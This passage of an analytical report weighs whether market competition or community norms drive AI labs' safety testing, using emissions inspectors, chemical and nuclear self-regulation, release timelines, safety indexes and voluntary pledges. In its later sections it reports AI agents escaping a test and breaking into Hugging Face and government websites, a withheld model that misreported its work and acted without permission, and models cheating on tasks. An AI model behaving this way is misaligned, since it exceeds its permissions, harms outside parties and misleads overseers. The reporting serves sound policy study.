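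The comparison with AI is limited because these drivers wanted the inspector to break the rules, whereas few customers ask a lab for an unsafe model. Many do want new models quickly, and some want fewer refusals. Inspection stations have more in common with outside auditors than with labs. If each lab could choose and pay its own auditor, the auditors would have the same reason to be lenient as the inspection stations did.

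Evidence from other industries suggests that the effect of competition on misconduct depends on whether customers mind the misconduct. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions, which mostly harms people other than the buyer. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition* describes a study in which competition deterred misconduct. Companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had fewer injuries. Companies that misbehaved did worse in the market afterward, but only if they had strong competitors.

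One possible explanation is that competition lets customers switch to another firm, which deters practices they dislike and encourages those they want or don't notice. If so, competition between AI labs would do little to discourage harm to third parties.

### Inspectors who change employers

Vehicle emissions testing also provides some of the best field evidence on norms. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) used more than three million tests from 2003 and 2004 to follow 1,104 inspectors who had worked at more than one station. They estimated each station's leniency from tests done by the inspector's co-workers, adjusting for the cars tested, and then checked whether inspectors became more lenient at more lenient stations.

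Inspectors who changed stations only partly adopted their new co-workers' pass rates. When the new co-workers' pass rate was 10 points higher than the old ones', the inspector's own rate rose by about 1.8 points, or about 4 points at large stations. Inspectors who did more than 1,000 tests in the two years changed much less than those who did fewer. Most of an inspector's leniency therefore seems to stay with them when they change stations.

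The study compares each inspector's behaviour at different stations, so its finding can't be explained by lenient people always working for lenient employers. This comes close to holding the person fixed while changing the community. An inspector who moves to a station in another area might also face a different market, but Pierce and Snyder's estimate barely changed when they controlled for postal district. This control doesn't rule out differences in competition within a district, which Bennett and colleagues later found to matter.

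The main difficulty is that a new employer brings new incentives as well as new colleagues. The owner may tell inspectors to keep customers happy, or fire those who fail too many cars. Pierce and Snyder say that company policy, co-workers' norms and financial incentives are all consistent with their results, and that the explanation is probably a mixture. In separate research, Pierce reports that fraudulent inspectors, and the employees of fraudulent stations, kept their jobs for longer. This suggests that inspectors can benefit from leniency even when they are paid by the hour.

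Inspectors adjusted almost immediately, and the effect was no larger after the first month, which counts against a gradual change in their convictions. We can't tell from the timing whether they were responding to norms or incentives, because a newcomer can learn what colleagues expect as quickly as what the boss wants.

Inspectors also chose when to move. *Ethical fit, diversity, and attrition* reports that how long an inspector stayed at a station depended strongly on how well the inspector's past level of fraud matched the station's. Someone who had already become more willing to cheat might look for a station where cheating was normal. Randomly assigning inspectors to stations would solve this problem, but Pierce and Snyder had no such experiment.

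AI researchers often move between labs too. If they behave like the inspectors, a careful evaluator who joins a hasty lab will become somewhat less strict but keep most of the old habits. Those habits may have little effect on releases, because executives or a panel usually decide whether to release a model, whereas an inspector decides alone whether a car passes. The study also doesn't test the norms account's further claim that developers at different companies influence each other, because it covers only a workplace's influence on its own staff.

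### The chemical industry's voluntary code

An industry can try to create a norm by writing one down. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Its main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all the association's members had to adopt. Nash notes that such codes have emerged in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

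*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes Responsible Care, a chemical industry program whose codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much and by what means, and using less paper in the office could count. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the industry association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members that persistently broke the code, but it had never done so.

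The chemical industry association behind Responsible Care relied on embarrassment. It held thousands of meetings a year, at which executives could find out which companies were behind and press them to improve. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Responsible Care therefore approximates peer disapproval without lost sales. King and Lenox compared the association's members with other chemical companies and found that the members did not improve their environmental performance faster. They conclude that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Cunningham (1994) had also identified collective action problems in *Policing Pollution*, an Australian study of the same programme.

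This result is weaker evidence against the norms account than it may seem. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which members were following the code, so a company could join to improve its image without changing its practices. Signing the code is also weak evidence that managers believed their peers expected them to follow it, so there may have been no social norm as the first section defines it.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their progress. If non-members copied the programme or felt the same public pressure, the comparison would also miss some of the programme's benefit. Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

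The industry replied in the same article that it had since replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outside parties verify. King and Lenox's result therefore applies to the early version. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

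AI companies' pledges resemble the chemical industry's early Responsible Care codes when each company sets its own standard and judges whether it has met it. The chemical industry's experience suggests such pledges will do little by themselves, even if the companies meet often and agree on what is responsible.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

US nuclear operators created a stricter system when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant and rate it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a bad rating can raise a company's insurance costs.

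Operators also know that a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown its assessment to the commission, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat of closure makes criticism from peers much harder to ignore. It also makes punishment easier for the peers, who can report a problem and leave the penalty to the regulator.

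INPO's contribution to safety is hard to measure. Every US nuclear plant operator belonged to it, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the regulator tightened its own requirements after the same accident, Three Mile Island. The contrast with Responsible Care is still useful, but the two industries differed in several ways at once.

| | Chemical companies | Nuclear operators | AI labs |
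|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 180 in the association | A few dozen | A handful at the frontier, with many others behind them |
| Competition for customers | Strong | Weak, at least in INPO's early years | Strong |
| Who checks safety | The company itself, under the early codes | INPO, other operators' staff and the regulator | Mostly the lab itself, with some outside testers |
| Penalty for ignoring peers | Embarrassment, and expulsion in theory | Higher insurance costs, and possibly a shutdown | Mainly criticism, and some researchers refusing to work there |

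An accident at one company can damage all the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that this gives companies a reason to regulate themselves together, but also a reason to leave the effort to others. The number of companies matters because when there are only a few, each bears more of the shared damage and can watch the rest more easily. In this respect, the leading labs are more like nuclear operators than chemical companies. But a shared reputation is not enough to make self-regulation work. Bhopal damaged the reputation of every chemical company, and Responsible Care was still ineffective.

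A serious AI accident might not hurt all labs equally. If people blamed the technology, every lab could face new restrictions. If they blamed one careless lab, its competitors might gain its customers and would have less reason to help it avoid mistakes.

AI labs lack the penalties that supported INPO. They do not insure each other against accidents, and no US regulator licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Creating their own penalties could also be legally risky. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking an agreement, and a pact among labs to delay releases could raise the same problem.

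INPO's experience is hard to apply to AI mainly because its members faced little competition. When the operators founded it, most American electric utilities were local monopolies with state-regulated prices. A utility that shut down a reactor for repairs lost money but kept its customers. INPO therefore provides some evidence that peer review with penalties can work among companies that aren't racing each other, but almost none about whether it would work among companies that are.

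## How AI companies' releases have varied with competition

AI labs race each other, and part of what they do before a release is on record in system cards, survey answers and outside testers' statements, which come from named organisations. Most accounts of time pressure come from unnamed staff who spoke to newspapers. These staff were close to the events but may have seen only part of them.

### Testing time, from GPT-4 to o3

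OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had given testers only days to evaluate o3, a more capable model it was about to release. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says people involved described the work as less thorough and short of resources. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper had eight sources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one of the eight, a current tester, who thought OpenAI should have been getting more cautious.

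Some dangers take a long time to find. A source in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* said GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing.

The tests had reportedly become narrower too. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as weapons development, by training a version of the model on custom data to see how dangerous it could become. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, weaker models. Testers also sometimes worked on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model.

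OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports part of the testers' account. It published its results for o3 on 16 April 2025, according to its archive. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time". METR also used only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and expected that more effort would reveal better performance, so its results were a minimum estimate of what o3 could do.

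OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that an internal safety group judged both models below the company's "High" risk threshold in every category it tracks. If the testers were as hurried as they said, that finding is weak evidence that o3 was safe.

The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI. This is direct testimony for the market account, although testers may not know why executives set a deadline. OpenAI also had far fewer serious competitors when it tested GPT-4, and its tests have since become shorter, as the market account predicts. But tools, staff, the frequency of releases and other labs' habits changed in the same two years, and any of them could have shortened the tests.

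### Faster tools and smaller steps

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, surveyed AI companies about more recent models for its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks, for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respectively. Anthropic and Meta gave no figure.

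These figures cover only the outside group with the most time, so they don't show that testing has become longer since o3. Testers' limited capacity also affects what testing gets done. METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked capacity and had already begun a longer joint project with OpenAI.

A short test may be enough if a model is only slightly better than the one before. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching its High level for AI self-improvement, because it was only modestly better than GPT-5.4 at research and engineering. Google DeepMind treated Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update and referred readers to its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro for details. A lab that tests each of six updates a year for three weeks does about four months of testing in total, not far short of the six months that OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

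But small changes add up, and comparing a model only with its predecessor doesn't show how much has changed since the lab's last thorough examination. Automation also doesn't help with some tests, such as human uplift trials, in which researchers measure whether people with access to a model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has mentioned no randomised trial in its system cards since the one for GPT-5, and none of the nine companies in the index reported a trial for the flagship model under review.

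So the labs have kept automated tests and dropped one of the slowest tests. Time pressure could explain this, but so could a belief that another trial would teach them little. Shorter tests would be easier to attribute to efficiency alone if testers were as sure of their results as before, but METR's statement about o3 suggests they are not.

### Launches close to a rival's

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Windows Central recounts a report that the safety team had little time to test the model, and that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the team ran its tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The remark suggests that staff thought OpenAI had broken a norm by rushing, rather than followed one.

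The dates suggest that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google's announcements. But labs now launch so often that many releases will fall close together by chance. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, covered new models from OpenAI, Meta and xAI (by then SpaceXAI) in a single newsletter. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each of which launches a model on a random day in every 60. The chance that at least one of them launches within three days of any given date is

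1 − (1 − 7/60)⁴ ≈ 39%

A cluster of launches is therefore weak evidence that labs react to each other, and it reveals nothing about how much testing they did.

To show that a rival's launch shortened a test, a researcher would need the lab's testing schedule from before it heard about the launch. Suppose labs finish testing two days early on average when no rival launches during the test, and six days early when one does. The extra four days would be a reasonable estimate of the launch's effect, provided the launch was a surprise and the models being tested were otherwise similar.

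The same data could help distinguish market pressure from community norms as the cause. A rival's strong new product threatens a lab's sales whether or not it was tested well, so if market pressure is the cause, a carefully tested launch should shorten the lab's own testing about as much as a hasty one. If norms are the cause, a hasty launch should shorten testing more because it changes what developers regard as normal, and a careful launch might even lead other labs to test for longer.

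Planned testing times are not public. When large developers release a new frontier model, laws in California and New York require them to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply without disclosing how many days of testing it planned and how many it allowed.

### Investors and stock listings

Investors can discourage companies from delaying a release even when no rival is about to launch. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they face pressure to justify those valuations with steadily better models. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To profit from that spending, labs have to outpace their competitors and keep customers from moving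 to cheaper open-weight models.

The timing of investment is hard to interpret. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in the same month as the report about o3, but the money may just as easily have reduced the pressure on the company as increased it. A stock listing could also encourage caution, since a scandal just before the shares were sold would lower their price. Mills notes that President Trump and others point to civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to make their products safe.

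If researchers could compare a lab's safety testing before and after it committed to a date for a stock market listing, they would have useful evidence about the effect of investors. The lab's peers would be much the same in both periods, so a sudden fall in testing time would suggest that pressure from investors played a part. For now, the two labs preparing to list are also responsible for the best-known cases of restraint.

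### Different practices in the same market

In the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and the overall scores varied widely, from 0 to 4.3. If competition alone set the amount of testing, labs selling similar products should instead test about equally. In Polborn's model, for example, every developer ends up as lax as the least careful one.

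| Company | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Outside safety tests before the flagship's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | UK and US government institutes and several private testers |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | At least three private testers |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Eight private testers and advisers |
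| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | None reported |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | None reported |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | None reported |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None reported |

Labs also differ in what they publish about safety, and even the more careful ones are inconsistent. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

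A defender of the market account can reply that market pressure differs between labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weaker teams take more risks to catch up, and the three companies with the highest scores are also among those with the most capable models. Customers also differ. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files has reason to pay for reliability, while someone using a free chatbot may mostly want fewer refusals.

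Being behind doesn't fully explain a company's ranking, though. Meta and xAI both trail the leaders, but between the last two editions of the index Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of xAI's fall may reflect secrecy, since it left the institute's survey unanswered for the first time, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

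Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. Gemini 3.1 Pro was older than the two models whose safeguards held, so the comparison is a little unfair to Google.

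Google can afford better safeguards. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use in their products. Some developers can evidently afford these defences despite competition, which counts against market pressure as a complete explanation.

A lab's norms might explain why its models differ from other labs' models, but not why they differ from each other. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that the security company Gray Swan, whose tracker launched in December 2026, found wide gaps in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated on tasks in 8.0% of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. That gap probably has more to do with the models' design, their price or the effort Google spent on each than with what its staff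 consider acceptable.

Future of Life Institute says it also wants the index to change the labs' behaviour, by creating reputational pressure that offsets the rewards for putting profit first. If customers ignored the grades, this pressure would be close to peer disapproval with no loss of sales. The results so far are mixed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta improved, but xAI got worse and the leading labs weakened earlier promises to pause. Every major lab receives a grade, so there is no ungraded group to compare them with.

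### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave selected organisations access to help them secure their software. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks that used these flaws without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

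The people most at risk from a general release were users of the vulnerable software, most of whom were not Anthropic's customers. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to protect them, so the decision fits the norms account better than most releases do. But there are at least three other explanations.

Fear of liability or regulation is one possible explanation for Anthropic's decision in April. The company could have expected lawsuits and new restrictions if criminals had used its product to break into browsers. The US government did intervene later, ordering Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, within days of its public release in June. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request before launching it publicly on 9 July. These interventions came too late to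 have caused the April decision, but Anthropic may have foreseen them. They also make the summer's staged releases poor evidence of voluntary restraint.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve a very large model to everyone, in which case it gave up little by restricting the release. A shortage would explain why few customers got access, but not why Anthropic chose organisations that could repair software. If it had only wanted to ration computing power, it could have raised the price until demand fell.

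The restriction could also have been good business. It drew attention to the model's power, and Anthropic had less to fear from a delay because it was ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. In models of development races, a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. A better test of Anthropic's norms would be a case in which a rival was about to release an equally dangerous model.

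### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withdrew

OpenAI showed restraint in August 2026 without such an obvious lead. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

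Before the announcement, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework.

According to OpenAI, the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Staff must also stop a training run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On a strict reading of the market-pressure explanation, a company wouldn't accept such burdens while its rivals carried on.

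Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to, because it believed its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had worried OpenAI. Both labs were releasing some models to selected partners first or slowing releases, but neither was stopping. If labs simply matched each other's caution, OpenAI's pause should have made Anthropic more likely to pause. Two weeks may have been too short for that effect to appear, and Anthropic may have sincerely judged its own risk to be lower.

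OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again from 20 September to 1 October, after it disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. During the pause, it withdrew a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in October. Researchers had found that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe.

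Accounts differ on how final the decision was. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November, so the company lost only weeks.

In 2024, OpenAI reportedly planned the launch party for GPT-4o before testing it. In 2026, it called off a launch because of test results, although competition had hardly weakened. This is hard to explain if more competition always means less caution. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called the decision "great news", and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

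The comparison with a car also suggests a commercial explanation. An agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions would mostly harm the customer using it. Customers would probably notice, and some would leave. OpenAI therefore had a business reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra that Anthropic lacked with Mythos, which makes OpenAI's decision weaker evidence of a community norm.

Politics could also have contributed to OpenAI's decision, which it announced a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump at the White House. Technology companies were then facing new pressure over how people could abuse their models. Barez wanted independent oversight of such decisions because outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of how it made them.

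The August pause has a simpler explanation than market pressure or community norms, which is that OpenAI had just learned its systems were more dangerous than it thought. A company that cares only about profit would also become more careful on learning this, particularly after its own agents had attacked another company.

### Models that only staff use

Labs use new models internally before they sell them, often with less testing. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its model only after many of its own teams had begun using it. It gave the same answer in the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 survey. Another company in the 2025 survey had no formal risk-management requirements for internal use, while a third required the same effort as for a public release.

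Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside labs had not necessarily had much safety testing. He thought this and missing safeguards may have contributed to some recent incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI has said it deliberately left safeguards off in the test from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems in the course of testing, and the company said these models lacked the monitoring it applies to its public ones.

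Testers have a legitimate reason to turn off some safeguards, because they can't see everything a model can do if it refuses dangerous requests. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which lets staff see what the model is doing without making it less capable.

Pressure to make sales cannot by itself explain why labs undertest models that only their staff use, since no customer is waiting for them. Competition between labs might explain it. Staff use these models to write code and do research, so a month of testing before internal use could delay the next product by nearly as much as a month of testing before release. On this view, labs undertest internally because research speed matters to them as much as sales speed.

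Another explanation is convention. Developers and lawmakers have mostly thought of safety testing as something a company does before public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers models that it has released, but covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. If developers share the assumption that a model inside the company isn't yet "deployed", they may feel no obligation to test it before using it internally.

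Meta's answers suggest that labs have some choice despite competition. Meta is behind OpenAI and so has more reason to hurry, but it said that outsiders finished testing its model Muse Spark before many Meta teams began using it. However, Meta may lose less than OpenAI by waiting if its staff rely less on their own company's models for research.

Internal use can also reveal dangers that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of staff a model built for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations hadn't caught, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write new tests. A small, closely watched trial like this is a form of safety testing. However, OpenAI didn't monitor all internal training runs and evaluations in which its most capable models could use tools until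 August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

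## Voluntary commitments and criticism from peers

A norm won't prevent many unsafe releases if developers follow it only when they lose little by doing so. Labs' promises, and their reactions when one of them breaks a promise, give some indication of how much they would sacrifice to maintain a norm.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards against a type of danger, such as help with biological weapons, once it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities of that type and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

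OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's carelessness could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Refusing to help a terrorist achieves less if the terrorist can get the same help from another company's model. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Two labs with this clause couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay above the other. But a single lab without such a rule could draw all the others down to just above its own level, much as the least strict developer sets the standard in Polborn's model. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 5%, and each lab that then loosens its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each lab could call its contribution too small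 to matter, but five labs together would add 2.5 points.

Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, its internal safety group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The duty to announce a change doesn't clearly apply to this routine judgement.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

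### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else was doing.

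Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies could no longer do useful safety research. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

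Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which rivals force it to choose between pausing and falling behind, "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. In a stag hunt, losing confidence that others will be cautious is enough to make a developer abandon its own caution.

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

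| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay as needed to do so |
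| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to wait in a close race where one competitor is careless, which is when pausing would put it at the greatest disadvantage. The second commitment is a very demanding form of conditional cooperation, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of proving that they were careful, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Most participants who made their restraint conditional in Riehm and colleagues' market experiment set much less demanding conditions.

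The new policy also has some stricter rules, which make it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse without anyone noticing. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other companies' models already pose, it must explain the comparison. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must both approve.

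Anthropic can still change the rules itself. It kept the appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in April 2026, and it had issued two more versions by 26 May.

### Reciprocity and market pressure in the same documents

In their written policies, OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, and Anthropic promises to match competitors who are careful. Neither policy is quite the grim trigger of game theory, because neither requires retaliation. If OpenAI did relax its safeguards, it would hurt the careless rival only by winning back customers who dislike refusals.

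The policies also include much of the market-pressure explanation. Anthropic describes the same collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019, and admits that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Still, neither company gives lost sales as its reason for making its policy depend on what rivals do. OpenAI argues that caution achieves less when others are careless, and Anthropic argues that a lab that falls behind loses influence over safety.

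The details of the rules are more informative than the stated reasons. OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival is careless. This fits reciprocity better than commercial pressure, because a strong product from a careful rival would threaten sales just as much. Anthropic's promise to wait when it has a clear lead fits the market account better, because it depends on how close competitors are, not how they behave. In effect, Anthropic is predicting what would happen if it had no rivals. But a company that cared only about profit would have little reason to promise a delay beyond what customers and courts require, so the promise also implies another motive, provided Anthropic keeps it.

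A written policy is weak evidence of motive. A company that finds a promise inconvenient will prefer to blame its competitors, and readers can't tell from the text whether the company believes what it writes.

Breaking the promise drew criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Critics also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Under the norms account, one prominent developer's retreat can lower what people expect of the rest.

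The criticism doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. It had the highest score in the summer's *AI Safety Index*, and by September its leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### Who kept the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models with red teams, protecting model weights from theft and reporting on safety. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the sixteen companies had kept the commitments.

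The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

| When they signed | Score for each company | Average |
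|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(Adobe's score may be a misprint, since the September average comes to 45% only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Early signers scored higher, but so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. This gap could support the norms account if regular contact with peers raised the members' standards, but the six members are also the July signers without Inflection, so the scores can't separate the effect of the forum from that of signing early. They are also large or well-funded companies that build frontier models, and Wang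 and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July signers' business better. Inflection signed in July but never joined the forum, and it scored no better than the weaker September signers. However, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024, so its low score is weak evidence about the forum's effect.

Companies kept some commitments much better than others. All sixteen reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues note that doing so is in the companies' commercial interest. Companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams had covered every risk named in the commitments, or that they shared non-public information with the government. This roughly fits the market account, since companies did best where compliance also helped to sell the product.

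There is also some evidence of a working shared standard. Eight of the companies made models that produce sound or images, and they averaged 84% on labelling such content as AI-generated. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition that writes the technical standard for those labels. But labelling is a small burden compared with delaying a release, so it is a poor test of whether a norm holds when the burden is large.

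The scores measure disclosure rather than compliance, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps quiet about it for security reasons could score low. Other scores may be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. They had no evidence of what companies would have done without the commitments, so a high score doesn't show that signing changed anything. xAI wasn't scored because it never signed.

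### Checks on the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Four more companies joined later.

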